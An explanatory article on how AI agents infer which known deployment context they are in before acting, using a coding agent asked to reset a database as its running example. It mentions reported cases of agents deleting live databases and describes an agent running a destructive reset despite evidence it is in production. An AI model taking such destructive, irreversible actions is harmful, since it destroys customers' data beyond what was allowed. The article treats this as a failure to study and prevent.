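# How an AI agent can recognise a known deployment context before it acts

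## What is the problem of recognising a deployment context?

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out, often many in a row without a person approving each one. One agent may work in several settings, and an action that is right in one can do harm in another. To recognise its deployment context, the agent has to work out which known setting it is in, or that it is in none of them, before it acts on a wrong assumption. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards), control engineering, pattern recognition and robotics have each studied part of this problem, mostly under different names.

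Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a company's computers, to reset a database by deleting every table and rebuilding it from a script with sample data. The agent has worked with three databases at this company. The first is a disposable test copy that any engineer may wipe at any time. The second is the staging system, a near-replica of the live service where several teams try out their releases. Resetting it loses no customer data but may set colleagues back a day's work. The third is production, which holds the customers' records. The same short command resets all three, so a command that is routine on the test copy is ruinous in production. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, and Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that agents deleted live databases in 2026.

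### Contexts, beliefs and consequential actions

A context is the set of features of a setting that stay fixed during a task and change what actions do or what is permitted. "Production database" is a context, and so is "icy road" for a delivery robot. For software, the relevant features include much more than the machine. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for assessing agents, includes the model version, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment and the accountable owner in a deployment's identity. It treats an agent with read-only credentials in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as a different risk from the same product with production credentials. That seems right for the database too, because the reset fails with a read-only password.

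The agent's context library holds the contexts it has met before, each with a model of how that context behaves, a policy for acting in it, or both. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has observed. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the contexts in the library. It revises this belief by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. The coding agent, for example, might put 90 per cent on the test copy, 8 on staging and 2 on production. Roboticists use the word "belief" more broadly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over everything about the robot and its surroundings that matters to the task, whereas here only the context is uncertain.

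Whether 2 per cent is low enough depends on what the agent is about to do. An action is consequential if the harm it would do when the agent has misjudged the context is large or impossible to undo. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents that respond to cyberattacks, sorts countermeasures in this way. The agent may isolate an email or cut off a live session by itself, but it needs a person's authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. Sorting by type of action is simple and errs on the safe side, but it is too coarse to distinguish resetting the test copy of the database, which a script can rebuild in minutes, from resetting the customers' records, which no script can rebuild. The agent therefore has to judge an action against every context it might plausibly be in, including the unlikely ones.

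### The library as a set of Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP as having a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function, R(s, a), gives the immediate worth of taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the coding agent, the state is the content of the database and the open connection, the actions are commands, and the reward measures how well the outcome serves the company.

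Each context in the library is one MDP, so a library of K contexts is a finite set M₁, …, M_K. One of these is in force, but nobody tells the agent which. Raskin and Sankur (2018) study this situation in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, for MDPs that share their states and actions but differ in their transitions. Their example is a treatment guideline for two populations of patients who respond differently but whom doctors cannot tell apart by diagnosis. The therapy can adapt to how a patient reacts, and it has to work whichever population the patient belongs to. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the candidate models are all known in advance, and the only unknown is which one is in force.

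*RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) uses a latent MDP in which rewards may also differ between contexts. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) notes that much the same model has other names, including hidden-model MDP and contextual MDP. The database example needs this version because a delete command removes tables in production exactly as it does on the test copy, but the value of those tables differs. Contexts that differ only in their rewards can look identical to the agent until the harm is done, and in a company the reward signal may be a customer's complaint the next morning. The agent therefore needs other evidence, such as the server's name or the number of rows in a table.

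*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy example in which the state does not reveal the context. There are two contexts, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1, and the agent earns a reward only when the action and the context differ. If both contexts are equally likely, a policy based only on the state earns the reward half the time, whichever actions it chooses, while a policy that also uses the context can always earn it.

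A hidden context also changes what kind of policy the agent needs. In a single known MDP, for many goals, a policy that depends only on the current state can do as well as any other. Suilen and colleagues point out that this isn't true for a set of MDPs, where the best policy may need to use the whole history and sometimes choose actions at random. The history matters because two databases may show the same screen now even though they responded differently to a query ten minutes ago.

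Two standards are common for judging a policy under these conditions. One averages the policy's success over the contexts, weighted by the agent's initial belief, and the other counts only its success in the worst context. In *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, Bordais and Raskin (2026) proved that the best achievable worst-case value equals the best achievable average under the least favourable initial belief. An agent that cannot tell the three databases apart should never reset anything if only the worst case counts, but under the average standard it may reset one if production is unlikely enough.

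### When one context fits, several fit, or none does

In the easy case, one context clearly fits. For example, the server's name, table sizes and credentials all match the test copy, and nothing matches the other two contexts.

Several contexts often fit the evidence. Engineers build a staging system to resemble production, so the agent would see much the same things in both. More evidence may help it tell them apart. Bordais and Raskin use a card game in which a deck holds two copies of one card and a single copy of another, and the player may draw any number of times before guessing which card has the duplicate. The guess is never certain, since a misleading run is always possible, but enough draws push the chance of error below any chosen level. This works because the two possible decks give different odds on every draw. Raskin and Sankur allow for environments that the agent never manages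 to tell apart. If staging and production returned the same answer to every harmless query, the agent would learn nothing from a thousand queries. The agent needs to resolve the ambiguity only when the remaining contexts call for different actions. Counting the rows in a table, for example, is fine in all three databases, so the agent can do it without knowing where it is.

Sometimes no context in the library describes a situation well enough to act on. This is a no-fit case. For example, a colleague might restore last month's production backup onto a test server to investigate a billing dispute. The server's name suggests a test copy and its contents suggest production, but neither context fits, because the data are real, customers do not depend on the machine, and the colleague's findings exist nowhere else.

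Finally, the context can change during the task. The connection may switch to another server after a fault, or the developer may log in to production in the same window. Biedenkapp's example is a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass, where the friction is different, to let a pedestrian pass, and then steps back. The models above assume that the context stays fixed, which is much of why they are tractable. Under that assumption, old evidence remains valid and the agent's uncertainty about the context can, on average, only shrink. After a switch, the agent's earlier evidence is about the previous context and may no longer apply.

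Biedenkapp also distinguishes allogenic factors, which the environment imposes, from autogenic factors, which arise from the agent's own behaviour or internal state. Allogenic factors include gravity, terrain, the weight of a load and abstract matters such as the speed limit on the other side of a border. They tend to stay constant for long stretches and then jump. Autogenic factors, such as a robot's battery level, the wear on its joints or the sub-task it has set itself, change more smoothly. An agent can identify an allogenic factor but cannot influence it, whereas it can change an autogenic factor, sometimes without intending to. The coding agent did not decide which server holds the customers' records, but it may well have decided, six commands ago, to load a different configuration file, and that file may have directed its next command to production. An agent that checks its surroundings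 only at the start would miss a change that it caused later. Biedenkapp concedes that the distinction is not sharp, since whether another agent counts as part of the environment depends on whether it reacts to what the first one does.

### Closed-set and open-set recognition

Identifying which known context an agent is in is a closed-set problem, while deciding whether the context is known at all is an open-set problem, and a method that does the first well can be useless for the second. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) criticises traditional classifiers because they must assign every input to one of the classes from their training. A belief over three databases has the same defect. Its three probabilities must add up to one, so the restored backup has to be counted as one of the three. If the server's name weighs heavily in the calculation, the agent may be 95 per cent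 sure that it is on the test copy. The test copy can get that figure even if it fits the evidence poorly, because it only has to fit better than staging or production.

Open-set recognition adds the option of rejecting an input as unknown. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the usual procedure, familiar from face recognition. The system compares a new sample with a stored prototype of each known class, finds the closest, and accepts the match only if the similarity reaches a threshold. It can mistake one known class for another (misidentification), accept something unknown as a known class (false acceptance), or reject a sample that belongs to a known class, perhaps because the picture was blurred (false rejection). A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.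 The paper itself uses a Bayesian model that assigns some prior probability to classes outside the known ones. For an agent, that would mean a belief with a fourth entry, "somewhere else".

### What three neighbouring fields contribute

In control engineering, system identification means building a model of a system from its inputs and measured outputs. Zadeh coined the term in the late 1950s, according to *Deep networks for system identification* (2023). *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic task as exciting the system with inputs, recording the outputs, and finding a model that also holds for new data. The attention to inputs is the part that is useful for context recognition. One classical result in the survey is that, for linear systems whose laws do not change over time, a single long recording with sufficiently varied inputs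 is enough to check whether any shorter recording came from the same system. Control engineering also has its own version of the library. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) derives a controller for a system whose uncertain parameters belong to a finite set. The controller balances learning about the system against controlling it well.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether observations come from conditions unlike those of training or calibration. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and groups it with open-set recognition and three kinds of anomaly detection, which had developed separately despite their common aims. An agent that recognises when its competence no longer applies can defer to someone else or fall back on a safe controller, according to *OOD-RL-Bench*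 (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). The same paper explains that methods for image classifiers do not carry over directly, because an agent's actions shape its next observations and the anomaly may lie in how the system responds, even when every single observation looks normal. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) separates two cases. An agent may reach an unfamiliar state in a familiar environment, such as a new table in the usual test copy of a database, or it may work in an environment with different transitions, such as a database that repeats every deletion at a second site.

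Sim-to-real practice means training a robot in a simulator and then using it in the physical world. Simulators get many things wrong, such as friction, contact and battery behaviour, and a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting those errors. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given policy does in each. Nobody can close the reality gap entirely, but a robust policy can succeed despite it. The models in a context library are also never exact, so "fits" can only mean that a model is close enough for the policy to work. How close it must be depends on the action the agent is considering.

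### Three ways to fail

An agent makes a wrong match when it mistakes one known context for another, for example when it believes it is working on the test copy but is in production. Erlygin and colleagues call this misidentification. If the agent relied on habit and never checked the server's name, the error is still a wrong match, made on thin evidence. The natural remedy is better evidence, especially evidence that differs between the two contexts.

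An agent makes a false acceptance when it fails to notice that its context matches none of the ones it knows. It treats the restored backup as the test copy because that is the closest match among the three databases it knows. More evidence of the usual kind may not help, since it only ranks those three against each other. The agent needs a way to conclude that all three fit badly.

The remaining failure, disregard of the evidence, has no counterpart among the recognition errors, because a face recognition system only returns a name and does not act on it. In this failure, the production server's name appears in the output of the agent's last command, and the agent may even have recorded this in its working notes, but it runs the reset anyway because the developer asked for one. A permission that blocks the command might have saved the data, but better recognition would not have. All three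 failures can leave the same empty database, so to tell which one occurred, an investigator has to reconstruct what the agent had observed and concluded before it ran the command.

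## How does an agent infer which known context it is in?

An agent can treat each context in its library as a hypothesis about where it is, and compare how well the hypotheses predicted what it has just observed. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a belief. If b(c) is the probability the agent gave to context c before an observation o, its new probability is

b′(c) = P(o | c) · b(c) / Σₖ P(o | k) · b(k)

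The likelihood P(o | c) is the probability of seeing o in context c, and the sum runs over every context k in the library. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to one. An observation therefore changes the belief only if it is more likely in some contexts than in others. If a strange error message is equally rare on all three databases, the coding agent can't use it to infer which one it is connected to.

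### The database example in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at anything, the coding agent gives the test copy a probability of 0.70, staging 0.25 and production 0.05, perhaps because past reset requests were split in those proportions. It then runs a harmless query for the time of the latest write and finds rows less than an hour old. Customers write to production almost constantly, so the likelihood of finding rows this recent is 0.95 there. It is 0.30 on staging and only 0.05 on the test copy, which sits idle most of the day. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.035 for the test copy, 0.075 for staging and 0.0475 for production. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1575, gives probabilities of 0.22, 0.48 and 0.30, so production is now six times as probable as it was before the query.

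Next the agent notices the word "test" in the name of its connection. The likelihood of seeing that word is 0.90 in the test copy, 0.40 in staging, where teams try out releases, and 0.05 in production, since somebody may have pointed an old test configuration at the live server. The agent now assigns a probability of 0.49 to the test copy, 0.47 to staging and 0.04 to production.

| Belief | Test copy | Staging | Production |
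|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After finding recent rows | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| After "test" in the name, if the cues are independent | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| After "test" in the name, if they are not | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Recent rows favour production over the test copy by 19 to 1, and the name favours the test copy over production by 18 to 1, so the odds between them barely change. Staging has gained most, because neither cue counts heavily against it. The order of the cues doesn't matter as long as the context stays the same.

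The third row of the table assumes that, within any one context, the connection's name is independent of whether the rows are recent. That assumption could fail. A test copy seldom holds recent rows, and when it does, the usual reason might be that an engineer is running a load test and has renamed the connection "load". Something similar might happen on staging. The agent then needs the probability of seeing "test" in the name given that the rows are recent, which could be as low as 0.10 for both test and staging, against 0.05 for production. These figures give the belief in the last row of the table, where production is nearly five times as probable as in the third.

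A cruder form of the same mistake is to count one piece of evidence twice. If the connection took its name from a configuration file, finding "test" in that file as well adds no information. An agent that applied the likelihoods again would reach 0.70, 0.30 and 0.003, lowering its probability of being in production from 0.04 to 0.003 without any new evidence.

### A bank of models running in parallel

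An agent that has a working model of each context can use the models' prediction errors to infer which context it is in, without anyone specifying a likelihood for each cue. Control engineers have long used this approach. Narendra and Balakrishnan (1997) described intelligent control as recognising which of several environments a controller is in and responding suitably. In multiple-model adaptive control, the system stores several models of the machine it controls, each paired with a controller that engineers designed beforehand. Each model predicts the next measurement, a supervisor compares the predictions with the sensor readings, and the controller paired with the most accurate model takes over.

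The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) adds an adjustable model that keeps learning alongside the fixed ones and replaces them once its error is lower than that of the best fixed model. According to Han and Narendra, switching to the closest fixed model gives a fast response, and tuning from there improves the response more slowly.

A controller for racing cars shows the arithmetic. AL-Sunni, Almubarak and colleagues (2025), in *LLA-MPC*, fill the bank with thousands of copies of one physical model of a car, each with different tyre and drag parameters drawn at random from a plausible range. At time k, model j has the squared error

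eⱼ(k) = ‖x(k) − fⱼ(x(k−1), u(k−1))‖²

where x is the car's measured state, u the control input and fⱼ the model's prediction. The controller adds up each model's errors over the last W steps and plans the next stretch of driving with the model whose total, Eⱼ, is smallest. This is closely related to Bayes' rule. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance σ² in every direction and for every model, and all models start out equally probable, then the probability of model j is proportional to exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²). The model with the smallest total is also the most probable one. Picking it and discarding the rest loses only the margin by which it won.

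The window W sets how quickly the controller discards old observations. A short window lets it detect a change of surface sooner, but noise can make it jump between models. A long window makes it switch smoothly but late. AL-Sunni and colleagues found that a small but not minimal window worked best on a simulated car whose tyres were wearing down. Plain Bayesian updating keeps every observation, which suits a fixed context but not a car that has just driven off foam onto a slick floor.

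In *LLA-MPC on Embedded Hardware* (October 2026), Liao, AL-Sunni and Dolan applied the method to a real vehicle, a small racing car with slippery plastic tyres. The controller compared 5,000 models over the last 60 steps, about a second and a half of driving at the top rate of 40 steps a second. A controller with one fixed model, fitted to rubber tyres at normal speeds, crashed in its third lap, while the adaptive one drove more than eight laps at the same average speed. On a course with several surfaces, the fixed controller completed one lap and the adaptive one more than six, with lower friction estimates on the slick parts and higher ones on the foam. These are demonstrations, not a statistical comparison, and the fixed model was a weak baseline because it described the wrong tyres. In one trial on an extremely slippery floor, the estimated cornering stiffness settled at the lowest value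 in the bank. The true value may well have been lower, but a rule that picks the model with the smallest error always returns one, even if none fits well. The estimate was still good enough for the car to complete the turn on which the fixed controller crashed.

Fekri, Athans and Pascoal (2006), in *Issues, Progress and New Results in Robust Adaptive Control*, survey about forty years of such designs and divide most of them into two families. In one, the supervisor switches controllers based on prediction errors, as above. In the other, the system computes a posterior probability for each model, which is a belief in the sense used here. They contrast both with gain scheduling, common in aircraft and jet engines, where a sensor reading of an outside quantity, such as dynamic pressure, directly determines the control settings. If every database carried a reliable label that the coding agent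 could read, the agent could do the equivalent of gain scheduling and skip the inference.

Fekri and colleagues choose how many models to keep based on the required performance. The designer first builds the best single controller for the whole range of conditions, and its performance is the floor. The designer then works out how well a controller could perform at each point in the range if it knew the conditions exactly, which gives the ceiling. A requirement such as "at least 75 per cent of the ceiling everywhere" then determines how finely to divide the range. If the floor already meets the requirement, the agent doesn't need to recognise which conditions it is in.

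### Bayesian Policy Reuse

To use a bank of models, an agent must be able to predict each context's next state. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015), the agent needs to know only what results its policies tend to produce. It faces a new instance of a familiar kind of task, with few attempts and no time to learn a new policy, so it must choose an existing one for each attempt.

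The agent starts offline with a library of policies, each learned on an earlier task, and uses it to group tasks into types. Two tasks belong to the same type if every policy in the library gets about the same return (total discounted reward) on both, so the types distinguish tasks only as finely as choosing a policy requires. For each type and policy, the agent then stores two probability distributions. The performance model, P(U | τ, π), is the distribution of the return U when policy π runs on type τ. The observation model, P(σ | τ, π), is the distribution of the signals σ that the agent will see while running π on τ. The agent fits both models by running every policy on sample tasks from every type, while a teacher tells it the type of each task.

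A signal can be any information that correlates with performance. The most informative is the full record of states, actions and next states, followed by the individual rewards, then the total return, which is easy to store but contains little information. Rosman and colleagues compared the three in 1,000 simulated calls to a bank's telephone service, which had to guess which of 20 language models suited the caller. The service lost less through wrong guesses when the signal was more informative, but it eventually found the right model with all three.

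Online, the agent starts from a prior over types. In each episode, it picks a policy, runs it to the end, receives a signal and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using likelihoods from the observation model. The simplest rule is to choose greedily, taking the policy with the highest expected return, Σ b(τ) E[U | τ, π]. A greedy agent may never try the policy that would have revealed its mistake, so the paper tests rules that also explore. Under one rule, the agent samples a type from its belief and plays the best policy for that type. Under another, expected improvement, it favours policies that are likely to beat the best return it currently expects. Other rules favour policies that reduce the uncertainty of the belief or improve the next choice.

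The paper illustrates the loop with a robot golfer that cannot measure the distance to the hole. It can choose from four clubs and has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. The new hole is 179 yards away. The robot begins with the longest club and overshoots by 35 yards, but detects only that the ball went 20 to 50 yards too far. That result is typical of this club on the 170-yard hole, so the robot switches to the club that suited that hole, which is also the right one here. By the third shot, its belief has settled on the 170-yard hole, with an uncertainty of zero to four decimal places. The robot is then nearly certain which practice hole is most useful, but it still does not know the distance to the new one.

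A larger experiment concerns a wildlife reserve where poachers may hide at any of 68 locations. A base station has one policy for each location. It sends out a drone once per episode and receives a noisy signal that is stronger the closer the drone came to the poachers. Hilltops give a wider but weaker view. With three of the selection rules, the belief converged in about 15 episodes, roughly a quarter of the number needed to try every location in turn, and with expected improvement it converged faster still. With two other rules, including the greedy one with occasional random choices, it did not converge within 50 episodes. This comparison averaged only ten random tasks, and the returns varied widely. Rosman and colleagues also compared the method with UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, over 50 tasks. UCB1 was slower because each flight updated its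 estimate for only one policy, whereas in their method a flight that finds nothing changes the belief about all 68 locations.

Bayesian Policy Reuse measures success by average regret, the return lost per attempt by not choosing the best policy in the library from the start. This suits a drone, which can fly to the wrong hill and come back. But the coding agent's first attempt may be the reset itself, and if that empties the production database, a low average doesn't make up for the loss. The method gives the agent a belief about which context it is in, but doesn't settle how strong that belief must be before the agent takes a consequential action.

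### Learning the observation model

The method has two drawbacks. If the signal is the total return, the agent can't update its belief until the episode ends. The agent must also run every policy on every type, and 68 policies and 68 types make 4,624 combinations. It must then run each new policy on all the old tasks, which may no longer exist. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022) addresses both problems by returning to predictive models. For each known task, it fits a function that predicts the reward and next state from the current state and action. The function is either a Gaussian process, which works with few samples, or a neural network. The likelihood of a new observation is the height of a normal curve centred on the prediction. The agent can therefore update its belief after every step and switch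 policies mid-episode. Adding a context takes one new model, fitted to samples from that context alone.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five simulated control problems, using new tasks similar to those in the library and running ten episodes of each. The method beat the older version in all five. In a navigation task, where returns closer to zero are better, it averaged −55 against −193. On balancing a pole the gap was small, 98 against 95. In the simpler problems the agent identified the right policy within a few steps of the first episode, so it did not spend that episode on a wrong one. In two of them, 200 samples per task were enough for the Gaussian process. The neural networks needed about 50,000 for a simulated ant and a simulated humanoid. In the lunar-landing problem the researchers fixed the random seed because terrain that changed with every episode made the dynamics noisy to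 learn, so that result is weaker evidence that the agent can recognise a context despite irrelevant variation.

The experiments also included tasks unlike anything in the library. If the agent's average return over several episodes falls below a preset threshold, it stops reusing policies and learns a new one. It then did far better than the older method on four of the five problems, as expected, since the older method could not learn new policies. The agent can detect an unfamiliar task this way only after it has done badly several times.

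### SPIRE

*SPIRE* (Jia, Lyu and colleagues, November 2026) combines most of these ideas in one controller and adds a check before the controller switches context. The controller moves simulated bodies using a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses, but the part that recognises contexts does not depend on the spiking. It can store up to six contexts and receives no context labels or warnings of a change.

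For each context that has had enough training, SPIRE keeps two models that learning in other contexts cannot overwrite. One predicts how the body will move, and the other predicts how good the outcome will be. After every step, SPIRE computes how far each context's predictions were off and uses the error e to update a running average: E ← 0.90 E + 0.10 e. An error keeps about a third of its initial weight ten steps later, so the average works like the racing car's window, except that older errors fade gradually. SPIRE then compares the average with the errors that are normal for that context, measured on 64 earlier samples, and ignores errors below the norm. The result is a score S, and the belief in a context is proportional to exp(−S). Scaling by the normal error prevents a context from being judged less likely merely because its dynamics are noisy.

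A shift in this belief does not by itself change the policy. SPIRE first runs motor probes if another context predicts better for some time, if no known context explains the errors, or if outcomes are worse than usual. During probing, it suspends learning and pushes the body by a fixed amount, alternately forwards and backwards along each axis, and records whether the outcome improves or worsens. At most 24 pushes yield a signature with one number per axis, and probing ends early if SPIRE confidently matches a familiar context. If the signature matches the current context, SPIRE stays in it. If it matches another stored context, SPIRE retrieves that context and its policy. If it matches none and there is room, SPIRE opens a new context.

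The test ran through five phases without a break, in the order A, B, X, C and A again, with 640 steps in each. In one of the three control problems, a hidden force pushed the body to one side in A, along the other axis in B, in the opposite direction to A in X, and in both the A and B directions at once in C. There were eight runs of each problem, 24 in all. SPIRE assigned the four situations to four different contexts, and when A returned, it was in the original context for 98.3 per cent of the steps. In B, X and C, it was in the matching context for 96.4 per cent of the steps. The remaining 3.6 per cent is about 23 steps per phase, close to the length of a full set of probes. On the return to A, the remaining 1.7 per cent is about 11 steps, which is consistent with a familiar signature cutting the probing short.

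The experience also helped with C. Because C combined A and B, SPIRE could blend their stored policies. It reached a set standard after 66 steps on average, compared with 109 for a fresh controller. Removing the stored policies for A and B slowed the learning, but removing the one for X made no difference.

To find out what recognition contributed, Jia and colleagues ran a version of SPIRE with a single shared context and no probes. On the return to A, this version scored 0.58 when steering to a target and 0.66 with a three-jointed arm, while the full system scored 0.86 on both. With the hidden force, both versions scored 0.83, so keeping the contexts apart was not necessary for remembering A there. SPIRE had no labels, but the timing of the changes made the test easier. Each came just after the body had returned to its resting position, where SPIRE is built to run probes once it has settled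 into a context. A change in mid-movement would have tested the running averages harder.

### Belief or nearest match

Many systems find the closest stored match, as a face recognition system does, and use its policy without computing a belief over contexts. This takes little compute and requires only a measure of similarity, not likelihoods. But the result doesn't show how close the second-best match was. In the independent calculation, the coding agent's belief after both cues was 0.49 for the test copy and 0.47 for staging. Retrieval would return only "test copy", as it would if the beliefs had been 0.99 and 0.01. Retrieval also has no natural place for the prior, so a rare context counts as much as a common one.

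Matching on one observation at a time also ignores history. In *Context Discovery for Model Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Hemion, 2016), two identical robots stand in front of identical doors, one leading to a kitchen and the other to a dining room. Both robots see the same thing, so an agent that picks the nearest match can only guess which context it is in, but a few observations after opening the door would settle it. Hemion proposes tracking the likelihood of each hypothesis over time and notes that the number of observations needed varies and cannot be fixed in advance, which is a reason not to use a fixed window. Hemion also assumes that a long enough sequence of observations will always remove the ambiguity, but this fails for contexts that respond identically to everything the agent does.

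Retrieval depends heavily on which features the agent uses to tell contexts apart. A robot that treated every difference in temperature or lighting as a new context would soon have more contexts than it could learn. *Autonomous learning of multiple, context-dependent tasks* (Santucci, Montella and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by having a simulated robot ignore all context features at first. The robot looks for relevant features, such as an obstacle near the target, only after it unexpectedly fails at a goal it had mastered. From then on, it checks the features responsible for the failure whenever it pursues that goal. This keeps the library small and the lookup simple, but the robot must fail once for every feature it learns to check. In the database example, that failure could be the loss of the customers' records.

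An explicit belief keeps the alternatives, the prior and the history, but it also requires a likelihood for each kind of observation in each context. Poor likelihoods or hidden dependence between cues can produce a confident wrong answer, as the double-counted "test" did. Unlike a similarity score, a belief doesn't record how close the best match is in absolute terms, which the agent needs to know to notice an unknown context. SPIRE keeps both kinds of information by using a belief to rank the known contexts and a separate limit on how far a probe signature may lie from a stored one.

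## How sure must an agent be before an action it cannot undo?

The answer depends on how much harm the action could do as well as on the agent's belief. For an action a, the agent multiplies the probability b(c) of each context by the loss L(a, c) that the action would cause there, and adds up the products:

expected loss of a = Σ b(c) · L(a, c)

It then takes the action with the smallest expected loss, counting delay and effort as losses too.

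Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to wrongly resetting production, 20 to wrongly resetting staging, 0 to resetting the test copy, and 1 to asking the developer which database this is. After its two cues, the coding agent gave the test copy a probability of 0.49, staging 0.47 and production 0.04 (0.037 before rounding). The expected loss of a reset is 0.037 × 1,000 + 0.47 × 20, or about 47, so the agent should ask, even though the test copy is the most likely context. If the cues were not independent, production's probability rises to 0.18 and the expected loss to about 189, so the agent should still ask.

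Counting the same evidence repeatedly is more dangerous. If the agent counts the word "test" twice, the expected loss it calculates for a reset falls to about 9. If it counts the word five times, that figure falls to 0.7, which is less than the loss from asking. An agent that found "test" in five files, all copied from one configuration, could make this mistake and reset without enough evidence.

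If production were the only danger, the agent could reset without asking only when production's probability was below 1/1,000, which is the loss from asking divided by the loss from resetting production. The risk of resetting staging counts towards the same limit. With production at 0.0005, for example, staging could be at most 0.025. Setting aside critiques such as *Metis AI*, the rule implies that the threshold rises with the loss from asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model where the agent can also search for the answer itself, and searches longer before asking when the loss from asking is greater.

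*Metis AI* (2026) argues that expected-value calculations undervalue waiting before an irreversible act. It draws on Arrow and Fisher, who showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when new information may arrive. The objection is right about an agent that compares only "reset" with "never reset". It is much weaker if the agent also considers "find out more, then decide", because the calculation then includes the value of waiting.

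An agent can be sure enough of a belief to take one action but not another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. It can send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared rules for deciding which actions to check most closely, using 20 simulated runs of 120,000 actions each. When the agent focused on the actions it was least sure of, 14.75 per cent of task sequences included a seriously harmful error. When it also weighed the consequences and whether the action was reversible, 7.02 per cent did, with the same amount of computing. The simulation assumed how well each safeguard works, so it can compare the rules but doesn't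 show how much harm they would prevent in practice.

### Commit, hedge or find out more

Instead of committing to the reset or gathering evidence, the agent can look for an action that is acceptable in every context it has not ruled out. For example, it could load the sample data into a new, empty database and leave the existing one alone. It could then finish the task without learning which database it was connected to. If the extra storage and configuration count as a loss of 2 in every context, this is far better than a reset with an expected loss of 47, though slightly worse than asking the developer. If the developer is asleep and asking carries a loss of 10, using a new database is the best choice.

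### When a check is worth making

Gathering evidence is useful only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues show why with Bayes' rule. Suppose a check reveals for certain whether the database is production. There is a 3.7 per cent chance that the expected loss of a reset rises to 1,000, and otherwise it falls to about 9.8. The average is still 47, so the check helps only if the agent cancels the reset after a bad result. An agent that scored checks by how much they reduced the average risk of the reset itself would never run one.

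*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents whose plans have run into trouble. Diagnosis has value only when the agent's belief puts some probability on both sides of the point where its decision would change. A more uncertain agent doesn't necessarily gain more from a diagnosis, because the extra uncertainty may be between possibilities that lead it to the same decision.

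An agent can also choose badly if it looks only one check ahead. Suppose nobody is available to ask, and leaving the database alone has a loss of 5. The expected loss from a reset is still 9.8 if the agent rules out only production, because the database might be staging, and 70 if it rules out only staging, because the database might be production. Neither check alone would justify a reset, so each seems worthless, but together they could establish that the database is the test copy. Wang and colleagues' system, AMV-Guard, therefore considers pairs of checks when no single check seems worth running.

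Higher stakes do not always call for more checking. Ignoring staging, suppose that production has a probability of 0.04, that a check is right 99 per cent of the time, and that the losses are 1 for each check and still 5 for leaving the database alone. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, the agent should reset without checking if the loss from a wrong reset would be less than about 31. Between 31 and about 9,400, it should check first. Above that, it should leave the database alone without checking, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk to make the check worthwhile. A perfect check would remove this upper limit, provided the loss from checking was small enough.

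The researchers tested AMV-Guard on 640 cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated set of software tools, running each case three times. Some of the agent's memories were out of date, and some checks were unreliable or unavailable. The rate of harmful approvals was 67 per cent for an agent that always went ahead and 24 per cent for one that made every check it could. The rate was zero for both AMV-Guard and a simpler version with a fixed checking policy, but AMV-Guard spent a third less on checks. A broader measure of harm was still 7 per cent.

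### Context gathering as active inference

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) proposes a general procedure for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. Active inference is a theory in which an agent chooses actions both for their outcomes and for what they reveal. The paper uses "context" to mean any missing information about the task, such as a user's unstated preference, and not only the deployment context. Before acting, the agent lists possible questions, searches and tool calls. It predicts the possible answers to each and what it would believe after each answer. If the benefit of the best step outweighs its drawbacks, the agent takes that step, updates its belief and repeats the process. Otherwise, it acts.

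The proposal measures that worth either by the expected reduction in uncertainty or by the expected reduction in loss, assuming that the agent makes the best available decision both before and after the answer. The two measures give the same result only for a special kind of loss, and for the database they differ sharply. Asking "Is this staging?" would yield about 1 bit of information and "Is this production?" only 0.23 bits, yet production accounts for four fifths of the expected loss. Before a consequential action, an agent should use the measure based on loss.

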